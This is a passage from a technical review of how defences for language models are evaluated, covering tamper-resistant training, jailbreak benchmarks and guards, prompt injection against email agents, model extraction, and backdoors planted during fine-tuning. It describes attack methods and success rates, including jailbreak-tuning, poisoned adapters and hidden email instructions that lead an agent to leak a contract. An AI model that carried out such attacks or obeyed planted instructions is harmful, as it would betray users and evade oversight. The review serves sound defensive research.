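| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rewriting slowed the unfiltered model enough to make it look about as resistant as the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering of this kind "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once a tester allows for rewriting.

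The table does not fully support this conclusion. On unseen questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rewritten filtered model remained six points behind the unfiltered one, and three runs are too few to tell whether that gap is real. The comparison also gives only the filtered model a helpful rewriting. An attacker could look for a faster version of either model, so a fair test would compare the fastest version of each. Results from 293 updates on exam questions are also weak evidence about the effect of 10,000 steps on papers.

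Rosati and colleagues' theoretical result is narrower and more secure. They construct a tiny model whose output carries no information about the right answer, yet one training step makes it perfect because its inputs already support the task. Proving that a model contains no trace of the dangerous data would therefore not show that it would learn the subject slowly. They describe this as a limit on certification and accept that filtering can still be useful. The practical lesson for testers is to add rewriting to the list of attacks.

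### Filtering words and suppressing what remains

O'Brien and colleagues dropped whole documents, which discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in documents that pass the filter. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the best version, a marker replaced each medical token and the model never learned to predict it.

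At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computation, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30. These figures measure how little the filtered models knew at release, not how well the filtering withstood further training. RMU left its model with a much higher error on medical text than filtering did, but fine-tuning reduced the error almost immediately. To bring the largest models level with an unfiltered one, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU.

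*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression to data filtering. While the model trains on filtered text, an extra step after every fiftieth step pushes it to predict a sample of the removed medical documents less accurately. Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model's error on such papers.

| Defence, on models of about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
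|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from three times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at about a billion, though Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest model. General ability declined little. Performance in biology, the closest subject they wanted the model to retain, declined somewhat more than it did under document filtering.

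The ratio is large, but the amounts of training are tiny. A chip performing 400 trillion operations a second can train a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens in about half a minute. The lead also depends on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to about 16 million tokens and tested the models on medical questions, suppression held up only as well as token filtering.

Document filtering lasted 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, while O'Brien and colleagues report resistance up to 305 million. The studies use models of different sizes and cover different subjects, but how they define recovery probably matters too. Glarou and Jaggi stop when the model predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, and some of that improvement may come from learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues look for correct answers to exam questions.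 They also report results for one learning rate, whereas Glarou and Jaggi give the attacker the best rate for each model. The number of tokens a defence lasts means little unless the tester states what counted as recovery and how thoroughly they searched for a faster attack.

### Refusal under nine kinds of tampering

*TamperBench* is the broadest test of models that have the knowledge to answer harmful requests but refuse. It assumes an attacker who holds the weights and wants the model to comply with such requests and still work well. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

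Two of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text to imitate accidental damage. Three train it on harmful examples. One of these updates all the weights, one trains a small add-on, and one uses another language. Three more, called jailbreak-tuning, train the model to comply when a request comes with a particular kind of jailbreak prompt. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

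For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program made 40 attempts with different settings, a process called a hyperparameter sweep. It varied the learning rate, the number of updates (up to 1,024) and the format of the prompts, among other things. After each attempt, the team measured harmfulness H with the StrongREJECT rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1, and utility U with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge and reasoning. With U₀ as the model's utility before the attack, the result for the pair is

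harmfulness = max H_i, over attempts i with U_i ≥ 0.9 × U₀

The attack on internal representations got no sweep because each run cost seven to eight times as much as fine-tuning.

For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each model's highest score was between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it trained all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only a small add-on.

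Of the five added defences, only TAR lowered the worst case noticeably, from 0.88 to about 0.76. Even before any attack, though, the TAR model scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and 0.10 for guessing. Some of the loss came from the model often writing out an answer without the requested letter, but the score rose only to 0.24 when a language model graded the answers instead.

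TAR looks better on average than in the worst case, but the average matters only if attackers choose methods without knowing which work best. Across the malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Its average harmfulness score from a second StrongREJECT judge was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

These scores show how harmful a model can become within 1,024 updates, not how quickly it gets there. A defence that held for 900 updates would therefore score the same as one that held for 20. Publishing the best result at each number of updates would show the difference.

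### What the utility limit does

Without the 10% limit, the search would favour attacks that ruin the model's general abilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model complies with any request but is unlikely to give competent help with difficult ones. Counting it as a successful attack would exaggerate the danger, and could make a defence look weak because it failed to stop an attacker from ruining the model.

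However, the limit is weak because it is relative to the model's own score before the attack. An undefended model with a score of 0.45 gets about 252 of the 560 questions right, and the limit allows it to lose 25 of those. TAR's model gets about 101 right and may lose only ten, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can decide whether an attack counts. The limit also ignores any damage the defence had already done. If a defence destroyed the model, attackers would have almost nothing left to preserve. Testers therefore need the scores of both the undefended and defended models, which Hossain and colleagues report for TAR.

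Low capability can look like durability even within the limit. After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 for harmfulness and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time), but the small model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

### Default settings and tuned ones

Fixed attack settings can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with RMU and TAR at the lowest learning rate, and fixed defence settings can make it look weaker. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences with settings mostly taken from the original papers and applied each to three models. Four of the defences ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, and the models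 still became harmful.

That is a poor result for those versions of the defences, but the ideas behind them may still work. CTRL rewrites training data into a safer form. The original paper makes 50 passes through the data, which made the model forget so much that Hossain and colleagues cut the number to five. The model's ability still collapsed. It also collapsed when they trained on the same sources without CTRL's rewriting, so the choice of data or the training settings probably caused this.

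They therefore tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. Many such defences come from work on a weaker attacker who uploads data to a company's fine-tuning service, so the team also built a weakened attack with at most 64 updates and 2% harmful data. They found the best weakened attack on each undefended model, tuned the defence against it, and then searched again for the best attack on the defended model. The second search matters because otherwise the defence would only have to withstand the one attack it was tuned against.

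Tuning the defences' settings helped against the weakened attack. Booster brought harmfulness down from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The TAR version brought it down from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuned defences also reduced the models' ability less than default ones did in five cases out of six. Against the full attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or above whatever the settings.

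Based on Booster's result on Qwen, a company that sells fine-tuning but keeps its weights private could reasonably try the defence, tuning it on its own model. The result is almost irrelevant to a company that releases its weights, because it cannot limit whoever downloads them to 64 updates or 2% harmful data.

Even with a search of 40 attempts, the main tests can underestimate an attacker, because they fixed the number of harmful examples at 1,350. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising this number from 64 to 3,000 lifted the best harmfulness score from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

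### Larger models

The main results only cover models of up to 8 billion parameters, well below the size of the most capable open models. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on larger models, and size alone evidently did not protect their refusals. Harmful fine-tuning with a small add-on brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

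Those runs used undefended models and at most two attacks, so they do not show whether any of the added defences works better, or reduces ability less, at 70 billion parameters. Results from small models may understate or overstate how durable a defence is in larger ones. Suppression during pre-training became much more durable as Glarou and Jaggi's models grew, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pre-training, to recover what filtering or RMU had removed. Among small models, post-training was associated with slightly lower harmfulness after tampering in the Qwen family and slightly higher harmfulness in the Llama family.

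A large model with its refusals removed could be far more useful to an attacker than a small one that complies just as readily, because the small model may have little dangerous knowledge to share.

### One test for both kinds of defence

Hossain and colleagues focus on refusal rather than knowledge removal, although their software can run the WMDP questions. Running the same test on a filtered model would not be enough, because the StrongREJECT judge does not check whether an answer is true. Both kinds of defence should be judged by how much correct help an attacker gets.

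A joint test could measure whether a defence still holds after each step an attacker might take. The figures below are invented and give the number of correct, useful answers to 100 harmful requests.

| What the attacker has done | Model that knows and refuses | Model that never learned the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 |
| Trained the model to comply | 80 | 10 |
| Also trained it on papers about the subject | 82 | 40 |
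| Also put a relevant passage in the prompt | 85 | 80 |

The refusing model loses its safety advantage once someone trains it further, and the filtered model does so once someone supplies the information it lacks. A compliance score alone would show both models failing in the second row. An exam score alone would show the refusing model as dangerous from the start and would miss the value of its refusals against ordinary users.

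Each row would also need the attacker's budget, a search over attack settings, and a limit on how much ability the model may lose. Testers would need to train an undefended model in the same way to measure how many correct answers the attacker could get without breaking any defence. They could then compare refusal training and data filtering on one scale by reporting the smallest budget at which the number of correct answers passes a chosen threshold.

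Testing models on weapons requires experts to check the answers and produces dangerous text, so medicine is a sensible subject for a first version of the benchmark. Rathi and Radford have built part of it by training their models to refuse health questions. The token-filtered model refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones, so a developer who filters documents and then adds refusal training should check for over-refusal before release.

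## Testing filters, guard models and agent protections at deployment

If the company keeps its weights private, it can also put defences around the model and replace them without retraining anything. These defences act on the prompt, the generation process, the response, and what the model may do with tools.

To test a guard that only accepts or blocks prompts, a tester can run it on a labelled collection of prompts without running the model behind it. If an input defence rewrites prompts instead, for example by paraphrasing them, the tester has to run the model too, because the rewriting may spoil ordinary requests. Defences that act during generation read the model's internal signals or change which token it picks next. Most users of a commercial model cannot test these defences, because doing so requires access to the model's internals, which *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against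 Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls white-box access. To test a response guard, the tester needs responses that real attacks have produced.

The fourth point matters for agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a command line. The tester needs simulated accounts and files, and a log of everything the agent did, not just its responses. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an output check cannot undo an action the agent has already taken.

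The best place for a guard can depend on the attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested the guard WildGuard on prompts and, separately, on responses, with Vicuna-7B as the protected model. With an attack that disguises the request in a template, the attacker achieved 23% of goals when WildGuard checked prompts and 65% when it checked responses. With ReNeLLM, an attack in which a helper model rewrites the request, the attacker instead did better when WildGuard checked prompts, achieving 60% of goals compared with 38% when it checked responses. A benchmark that tests each guard in only one position can therefore rank it too low.

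### What the 2024 benchmarks fixed

Two benchmarks from 2024 still shape this work. HarmBench provided harmful goals, working versions of 18 attacks and a classifier trained to judge whether attacks succeeded, and it tested the attacks on more than 30 models. JailbreakBench provided 100 harmful goals in ten categories, a repository of attack prompts and a public leaderboard. According to Hong and colleagues, JailbreakBench compared five defences against four attacks on four models, while HarmBench included only one defence.

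Researchers could now use the same goals and the same judge, but they still had to make many other choices, including which helper model writes the prompts in attacks that need one. Hong and colleagues changed only the helper in one such attack on Qwen3-8B, and the success rate rose from 27% to 61%. The same defence will therefore look better if it is tested with the weaker helper.

### Three larger suites

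Three later suites cover many more defences: PandaGuard (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, May 2025), TeleAI-Safety (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) and CASCADE (September 2026). PandaGuard and CASCADE use JailbreakBench's 100 goals, and TeleAI-Safety takes many of its goals from earlier collections.

| | PandaGuard | TeleAI-Safety | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | 100 | 342 | 100 |
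| Attacks | 19 | 19 | 19, with five used to test defences |
| Defences | 12, with nine in the benchmark | 29 | 15 |
| Models | 49 | 14, but only one for defences | Nine, but mostly two for the safety of defences |
| Judges | A list of refusal phrases and three language models | 19 | HarmBench's classifier |
| Utility | Quality of ordinary answers (AlpacaEval), plus tokens used | No scores beside the defence results | AlpacaEval, plus false refusals (XSTest) for the final recommendations |

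PandaGuard covers by far the widest range of models, and its results show how much a defence's benefit depends on the model it protects. Every defence lowered the average attack success rate, but small open models gained more than large commercial ones. On Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time with no added defence, which leaves little room for one defence to beat another. The choice of judge also mattered, because verdicts from the phrase list and the language models agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

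The same problem with strong models affected CASCADE. Attacks almost never worked in pilot runs on the most capable commercial models, so CASCADE measured the safety of defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where attacks succeeded more often. This is a reasonable way to tell defences apart, but few companies would deploy either model in late 2026. CASCADE measured utility on three other models, so for most defences no single model has both a safety score and a utility score. Its recommended combinations kept working on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This gives some reassurance about those combinations, but it doesn't establish that the ranking of individual defences would hold on newer models.

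Chen and colleagues tested all 29 defences on Vicuna-7B alone, which at least makes differences between attacks easy to see. C-advipo, a form of adversarial training, was the best defence against a multi-turn attack called Morpheus, reducing its success rate from 77% to 1%. But it was the worst against DRA, an attack that disguises the request, where the rate fell only from 78% to 55%. Rewording requests in the past tense worked 54% of the time with no defence, and none of the 29 brought that below 35%.

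CASCADE reports an even sharper reversal between two defences, a perplexity filter and Prompt Guard. The filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, which is typical of text produced by a computer search. Prompt Guard is a small classifier that looks for attack prompts. On Vicuna, the filter reduced the success rate of a search-based attack called DSN from 93% to 1%, while Prompt Guard reduced it only to 60%. Against Adaptive, an attack that CASCADE runs as a fixed template despite its name, the filter left the success rate at 100%, while Prompt Guard reduced it to zero.

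Averaging over attacks hides this and makes the result depend on which attacks the tester included. Across CASCADE's five attacks and two models, Prompt Guard lowered attack success rates by an average of 54% and the perplexity filter by 19%. Prompt Guard completely stopped two of the attacks. Without those two, the published rates give an average reduction of about 23% for Prompt Guard and 32% for the filter, so the filter would rank higher. The team chose the five attacks for their strength against undefended models, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* acknowledges that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence.

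### The same defences in two suites

TeleAI-Safety and CASCADE overlap enough for a direct comparison. Both ran ReNeLLM against a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model with several of the same defences.

| Defence | Attack success in TeleAI-Safety | Attack success in CASCADE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter | 34% | 94% |
| Reminder to behave safely, added to the prompt | 8% | 92% |
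| Examples of refusals, added to the prompt | 5% | 97% |
| GuardReasoner, a guard model | 7% | 42% |

GuardReasoner is the only one of the four that helps in the second column, where the refusal examples are useless. The refusal examples do slightly better than GuardReasoner in the first column and need little compute, so someone reading only that column would choose them.

Part of the gap comes from the attack budget. CASCADE gives ReNeLLM 80 queries per goal and counts the goal as broken if any of them works. With that many tries, Vicuna complied with 98% of the goals even as plain requests, so the attack added nothing. But the budget does not explain the change in order. In single runs of 20 queries, CASCADE reports that the attack succeeded on average 63% of the time against the refusal examples and 13.5% against GuardReasoner.

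The choice of judge explains some of the remaining difference. TeleAI-Safety's 47% matches the average across its 19 judges, whose individual rates range from 1% to 63%. With HarmBench's classifier, the judge used in CASCADE, the rate is 34%, still well below CASCADE's 60% for a single run without a defence. The rest of the difference could come from the goals, the helper model or the way each team built the attack and the defences. For example, CASCADE's version of the refusal defence shows the model ten examples, while the original version used one or two. The published results don't show which of these matters most, even though the attack, the defences and the model have the same names in both suites.

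### Definitions and costs that don't match

Two different defences can even share a name. Like the original, the perplexity filter in CASCADE examines the prompt, and it uses a separate model for scoring. In their own tests, Hong and colleagues used a version that examines the response and needs the protected model's internal probabilities, so a company that can reach a model only through an online service could not install it. Attack success was 2.7 percentage points lower with this version than without it, but that result is almost no evidence of how well the original filter works.

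The review covers 272 studies, and its experiments use 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defences and three judges. One of the defences, RPO, adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. The judges gave conflicting results on whether it helped.

| Judge | Change in attack success with RPO, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads only the response | Up 3.2 | Up 2.1 to up 4.3 |
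| HarmBench's classifier | Down 0.8 | Down 2.3 to up 0.7 |
| List of refusal phrases | Down 2.0 | Down 3.5 to down 0.7 |

The phrase list is the weakest of these judges, so its favourable result deserves the least weight. However, a paper that used only the phrase list could still have reported a statistically significant improvement.

The resources that attacks and defences use are just as hard to compare. An attack's recorded query count may include calls to helper models and judges as well as to the target. Two attacks with the same count may therefore have sent very different numbers of prompts to the target, and a company that limits users' queries would stop one sooner than the other. Defences also differ in how long they take. In Hong and colleagues' tests, a run with SmoothLLM, which randomly varies the prompt and queries the model repeatedly, took an average of 104 seconds, compared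 with under six for a simple word filter.

The choice of utility test can also change whether a defence appears to harm performance. On five open models, SmoothLLM raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test by 13.9 points. Multiple-choice questions require so little text that a defence can do well on them while damaging longer answers. On GPT-5.4-mini, CASCADE's most protective recommended combination improved the AlpacaEval score by 1.4% but blocked 7.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, none of which the system had blocked without it.

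A model can have a low attack success rate because it fails to understand the attacks, rather than because a defence stops them. In Hong and colleagues' tests, Ministral-8B complied with 55% of plain harmful requests but gave harmful answers only 25% of the time, on average, across 16 attacks. Many of the attacks disguise the request as code or scrambled text, which small models often failed to decipher. A benchmark suite should also report the rate for plain requests, because the rate under attack alone would make this model look much safer than it is.

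### When the model can act

All of these suites score what a model writes, and CASCADE excludes agents. For an agent, an attack succeeds if it causes an unauthorised action or a data leak, and utility means completing the user's task.

Suppose the company's model manages a customer's email, and a stranger attempts prompt injection by sending it a message. The attacker controls only the content of that message. A tester could run the agent on many such tasks and report three rates:

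unauthorised-action rate = attacked runs with a forbidden action / all attacked runs

ordinary completion rate = unattacked runs with the task done / all unattacked runs

safe completion rate = attacked runs with the task done and no forbidden action / all attacked runs

The third rate is needed because an agent that stops work whenever it reads something odd will never leak a file, but anyone could disable it by sending it an odd email.

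AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, tests agents on 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking accounts, and on 629 security cases that combine a user's task with an attacker's goal. The attacker can plant text only in what the agent's tools return, such as an email or a web page. Code checks whether the agent has completed the user's task and whether it has carried out the attacker's goal, which avoids most arguments about whether a piece of writing is harmful. The standard attacks are fixed text, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence would stop an adaptive attacker.

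Two invented agents show why the measure has to change. Both read an email with hidden instructions while preparing a summary for the user.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Writes an abusive paragraph in its summary and sends nothing | Writes a polite, accurate summary and emails a private contract to a stranger |
| Judge that reads the summary | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
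| Check of the action log | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |

A jailbreak suite would rank an agent that leaks a contract as safer than one that writes an abusive paragraph, although most customers would much rather have the abusive one. The abusive paragraph is still a failure, because a hidden message has changed what the user reads. A benchmark should report the two failures separately, because a combined rate would count them as equally bad.

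The action log is not enough to settle the second case, because emailing the contract would be correct if the user had asked the agent to send it to that address. For each task, the tester therefore has to write down which actions the user has authorised. This is more work than collecting harmful prompts, and two testers may disagree, for example over whether permission to "share this with the team" includes a contractor.

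Suppose a third agent tries to send the contract and a permission system blocks the email. The attack has succeeded against the model, but the contract stays private. A company choosing a permission system should look at completed actions, since these cause the harm. A company choosing a model should also look at attempted actions, because the permission system may not cover the next tool the company adds.

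### When the attacker wants a copy of the model

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a smaller model on the responses. No single response needs to be harmful. The developer loses some of the value of its work, and the attacker can run the copy without the developer's guards.

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six extraction attacks and ten defences. Each attack in the table below had 1,000 queries to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to copy it. Similarity measures how closely the copy's responses match the original's, and repetition measures how often the copy repeats four-word sequences.

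| Attack | Average accuracy on six tests | Similarity to the original | Repetition (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

A different attack leads in each column. The top three are practically tied on accuracy, but Model Leeching's copy sounds nothing like the original, probably because the attack keeps only the extracted answer from each response. Accuracy matters most to a developer worried about a competitor's capabilities, while similarity matters more to one worried about imitation. Accuracy also overstates what the attacker has taken, because the smaller Llama model could already answer many of the questions.

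The defences have four aims. Some detect suspicious queries, some alter responses to make them poor training material, some add a mark that a copy should inherit, and one checks whether a finished model was derived from the original. Liu and colleagues measure performance on each aim separately and sensibly don't combine the results into one score.

Within each aim, the result still depends on the attack. Two query detectors, MMD and SEAT, detected QEDKS, an attack that generates its own follow-up questions, but mostly failed to distinguish SeqKD's queries from ordinary traffic. ADS, which alters responses, also worked against QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD or SODA. A developer who tested only against QEDKS would overrate all three defences.

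Liu and colleagues also let the attacker rewrite the marked responses before training on them. Translating the responses into French and back weakened a mark called Radioactivity, which made the copy harder to trace but also much less useful. Its accuracy fell from 58% to 49% and its similarity to the original from 0.377 to 0.088. For another mark, ADFP, the detector's score was zero both before and after rewriting. A tester who had only the later score might have wrongly concluded that rewriting removed the mark, when the copy had never inherited it.

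## Testing defences across stages and in combination

A company that releases a chat model has probably filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse and put a guard in front of it. Most tests try one such defence alone, against the kind of attack its designers had in mind. The company also needs to know whether a defence still works when the attack comes at another stage, for example whether hardening a model before fine-tuning stops a backdoor that someone plants afterwards. A tester can check this with one attack and one defence, but has to attack the whole combination to find out whether several defences protect the model better than the best of them alone.

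### Telling a backdoor from a broken model

An attacker can plant a backdoor at one stage and use it at another, so backdoors are well suited to cross-stage tests. The tester needs to measure how often the trigger produces the intended behaviour, how often that behaviour appears without the trigger, and how well the model still does ordinary tasks. Without the second measurement, the tester could mistake a broken model that misbehaves with or without the trigger for a successful attack.

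In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five small models as agents that operate a computer, using training data that was half poisoned examples. Every model carried out the attacker's action every time the trigger was present. The smallest model also did so on 5% of inputs without the trigger, and the other four on 70% to 100%, so anyone trying out those four would have noticed. The utility score did not show the problem, because all five models scored 100% for following instructions on ordinary inputs. When only a sixth of the data was poisoned, the smallest model carried out the attacker's action on 90% of inputs with the trigger and none without it, while one of the Qwen models never carried it out.

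Testers also have to check that the behaviour is the one the attacker wanted. In another test by Li and colleagues, the attacker poisoned 1% of the training examples to make models write negatively about a chosen topic. The models wrote positively about it in about 70% of responses, and never negatively. Li and colleagues count this as a successful attack because the tone changed, but an attacker trying to damage a reputation would have failed.

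### Attacks and defences from different stages

Li and colleagues ran attacks and defences within each of their three phases (before, during and after fine-tuning), then tried five pairings that they call cross-phase. One of the five belongs to a single phase by their own classification, since both the attack and the repair come after fine-tuning. They used three base models, which have had no alignment training (Llama with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen with 4 billion), and aligned versions of the two larger ones. They kept the hardware and scoring scripts the same wherever possible.

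Two pairings start from the same attack, which poisons the fine-tuning data so that a trigger switches off the model's refusals. Both repairs come after fine-tuning. Antidote prunes the model by setting to zero the weights that seem to contribute most to harmful answers. Safe LoRA pushes the changes made in fine-tuning back towards the direction of the original alignment training. The test used 50 harmful requests and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Each cell below gives the attack success rate before and after the repair.

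| Model | Pruning, with trigger | Pruning, no trigger | Projection, with trigger | Projection, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 94% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 96% to 100% |
| Llama 3B | 64% to 98% | 4% to 88% | 74% to 62% | 12% to 14% |
| Llama 3B, aligned | 84% to 44% | 0% to 0% | 80% to 70% | 0% to 2% |
| Qwen 4B | 70% to 70% | 0% to 0% | 62% to 36% | 0% to 0% |
| Qwen 4B, aligned | 4% to 6% | 0% to 0% | 8% to 0% | 0% to 0% |

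Pruning nearly halved the backdoor's success rate on the aligned 3-billion-parameter Llama but raised it to 98% on the base version. The base version's rate without the trigger also rose, from 4% to 88%, so pruning seems to have destroyed the model's refusals in general rather than strengthened the backdoor. It may even have destroyed the model's ability to write sensibly, since scoring with a phrase list counts nonsense as success. Either outcome would be bad for the company, but a better judge would have shown which one occurred.

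The starting rates in the table are also unstable. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the same attack on the aligned Qwen model succeeded 56% of the time before any repair, compared with 4% and 8% here. For the base 3-billion-parameter Llama, the rate was 96% in the earlier experiment and 64% and 74% here. Planting the backdoor evidently gives different results from run to run, and some of these differences are larger than the effects of the repairs. The fall from 84% to 44% is among the more trustworthy results, because that model started between 80% and 84% all three times.

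Projection lowered the rate on four of the five models and did little damage elsewhere. But the test used 50 requests, so a drop of ten percentage points is only five responses. Only the fall from 62% to 36% on the base Qwen model is clearly larger than chance would produce.

A third pairing tests a detector called BEAT against the same backdoor. BEAT adds a harmful request to each input and measures how much the input changes the model's response to that request. Its original paper reported an average AUROC of 99.6% on aligned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the five models here, AUROC ranged from 4.2% to 74.4%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. At 4.2%, the detector gave clean inputs higher suspicion scores than triggered ones almost every time. Reversing the scores would have made it an excellent detector for that model, but a defender would need examples of the trigger to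 discover this. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, BEAT caught no more than 2% of triggered inputs on any model. Li and colleagues suggest that BEAT depends on the trigger weakening a model's refusals, which cannot happen in the expected way if the model barely refuses to begin with.

The fourth pairing goes in the other direction, with the defence first. The team hardened the three base models with each of three pre-tuning defences (Vaccine, BackdoorAlign and RepNoise), then attacked the embedding layer, the part of a model that turns tokens into numbers. The attacker wanted the model to label positive reviews as negative, and had three triggers for each model. Of the 27 resulting success rates, 24 were 100% and three were 98%. (The paper's text says 26 were 100%, but its table has 24.)

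The defences failed completely, but they were not designed for this test. All three are meant to preserve refusals when someone fine-tunes a model on harmful data, and labelling reviews does not involve refusals. The result is still a useful correction for anyone who assumes that a "hardened" model is hard to attack in general, but it does not measure how well the defences do their own job.

The defences did not reduce any of the rates, though the same table's column of averages, between 86% and 90%, could be mistaken for a small benefit. Each average includes the rate without any trigger, which is about 50%, presumably because about half the reviews really are negative, and (100 + 100 + 100 + 50) / 4 is 87.5.

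### When there are no refusals to remove

In the last pairing, the attacker publishes an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users merge into their own models. The adapter contains a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows results on 99 jailbreak prompts for one of the two kinds of trigger tested.

| Aligned model | Refusal rate before the attack | Refusal rate after | Reported attack success rate | Change caused by the attack |
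|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 2.0% | 5.1% | 95.0% | Down 3.0 points |
| Qwen 4B | 99.0% | 9.1% | 90.9% | Up 89.9 points |

The Llama model complied with 98% of these prompts before the attack and 95% after it, so the 95% rate doesn't show whether the attack works. On Qwen, the attack removed nearly all of the model's refusals, although the reported rate was slightly lower than Llama's. The Llama model refused 74% and 82% of harmful requests in two of the team's other tests, so its low refusal rate before the attack is probably due more to the choice of prompts than to the model.

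The same problem affects the test of a repair. Applying Safe LoRA to the malicious adapter before merging it changed the success rates by at most about four points. On Llama this could not have shown much, since there were hardly any refusals to restore. A tester can make the problem visible by reporting the share of the damage that a repair undoes:

share undone = (rate after attack − rate after repair) / (rate after attack − rate before attack)

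On Qwen, with the second kind of trigger, the rate was 2.0% before the attack, 89.9% after it and 86.9% after the repair. The repair undid 3.0 of the 87.9 points of damage, or about 3%, which is good evidence that it fails against this attack. This share has no meaning for Llama, because its rate was lower after the attack than before it.

### Seven scores and three small models

Li and colleagues summarise their experiments by scoring the three sizes of model from 0 to 100 on seven axes, with higher scores better. Four axes measure resistance to weight edits before tuning, the extra protection from pre-tuning defences, resistance to poisoning during tuning, and resistance to attacks after tuning. The other three measure how well detectors separate triggered inputs from clean ones, how well repairs work, and how much ordinary ability survives the defences. No model led on every axis, and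 all three scored poorly for resistance to attacks after tuning.

The profile is a sensible checklist, but a company could not use it to choose a defence, because it scores models rather than defences. It also draws on the experiments within each phase and leaves out the five pairings. Averaging hides the sort of variation that matters most. On the smallest Llama model, for example, Safe LoRA completely removed the embedding backdoor in a news-sorting task but had no effect on it in the review task.

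Results from models this small also may not carry over to large ones. One attack that the team reproduced plants a backdoor in one language and relies on it spreading to others. Its original paper reported success rates generally above 90% on a model with 7 billion parameters and on GPT-4o. In the team's 24 tests of spreading, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the success rate was always zero. A developer who tested only small models would have dismissed an attack that worked on a commercial model.

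### Later training can undo an earlier defence

A company that adds a second trained-in defence changes the weights again, and may damage the first. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested this with six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness. They applied every ordered pair with different aims to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which makes 144 sequences. For each, they calculated how much of the first defence's benefit the second one reversed:

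share lost = (risk after second − risk after first) / (risk at start − risk after first)

On the smallest Llama model, for example, preference training cut the share of harmful responses from about 65% to 46.7%. An unlearning method then raised it to 51.0%, reversing 23% of the reduction. When the same method followed adversarial training instead, it cut the share further, from 29.5% to 25.9%.

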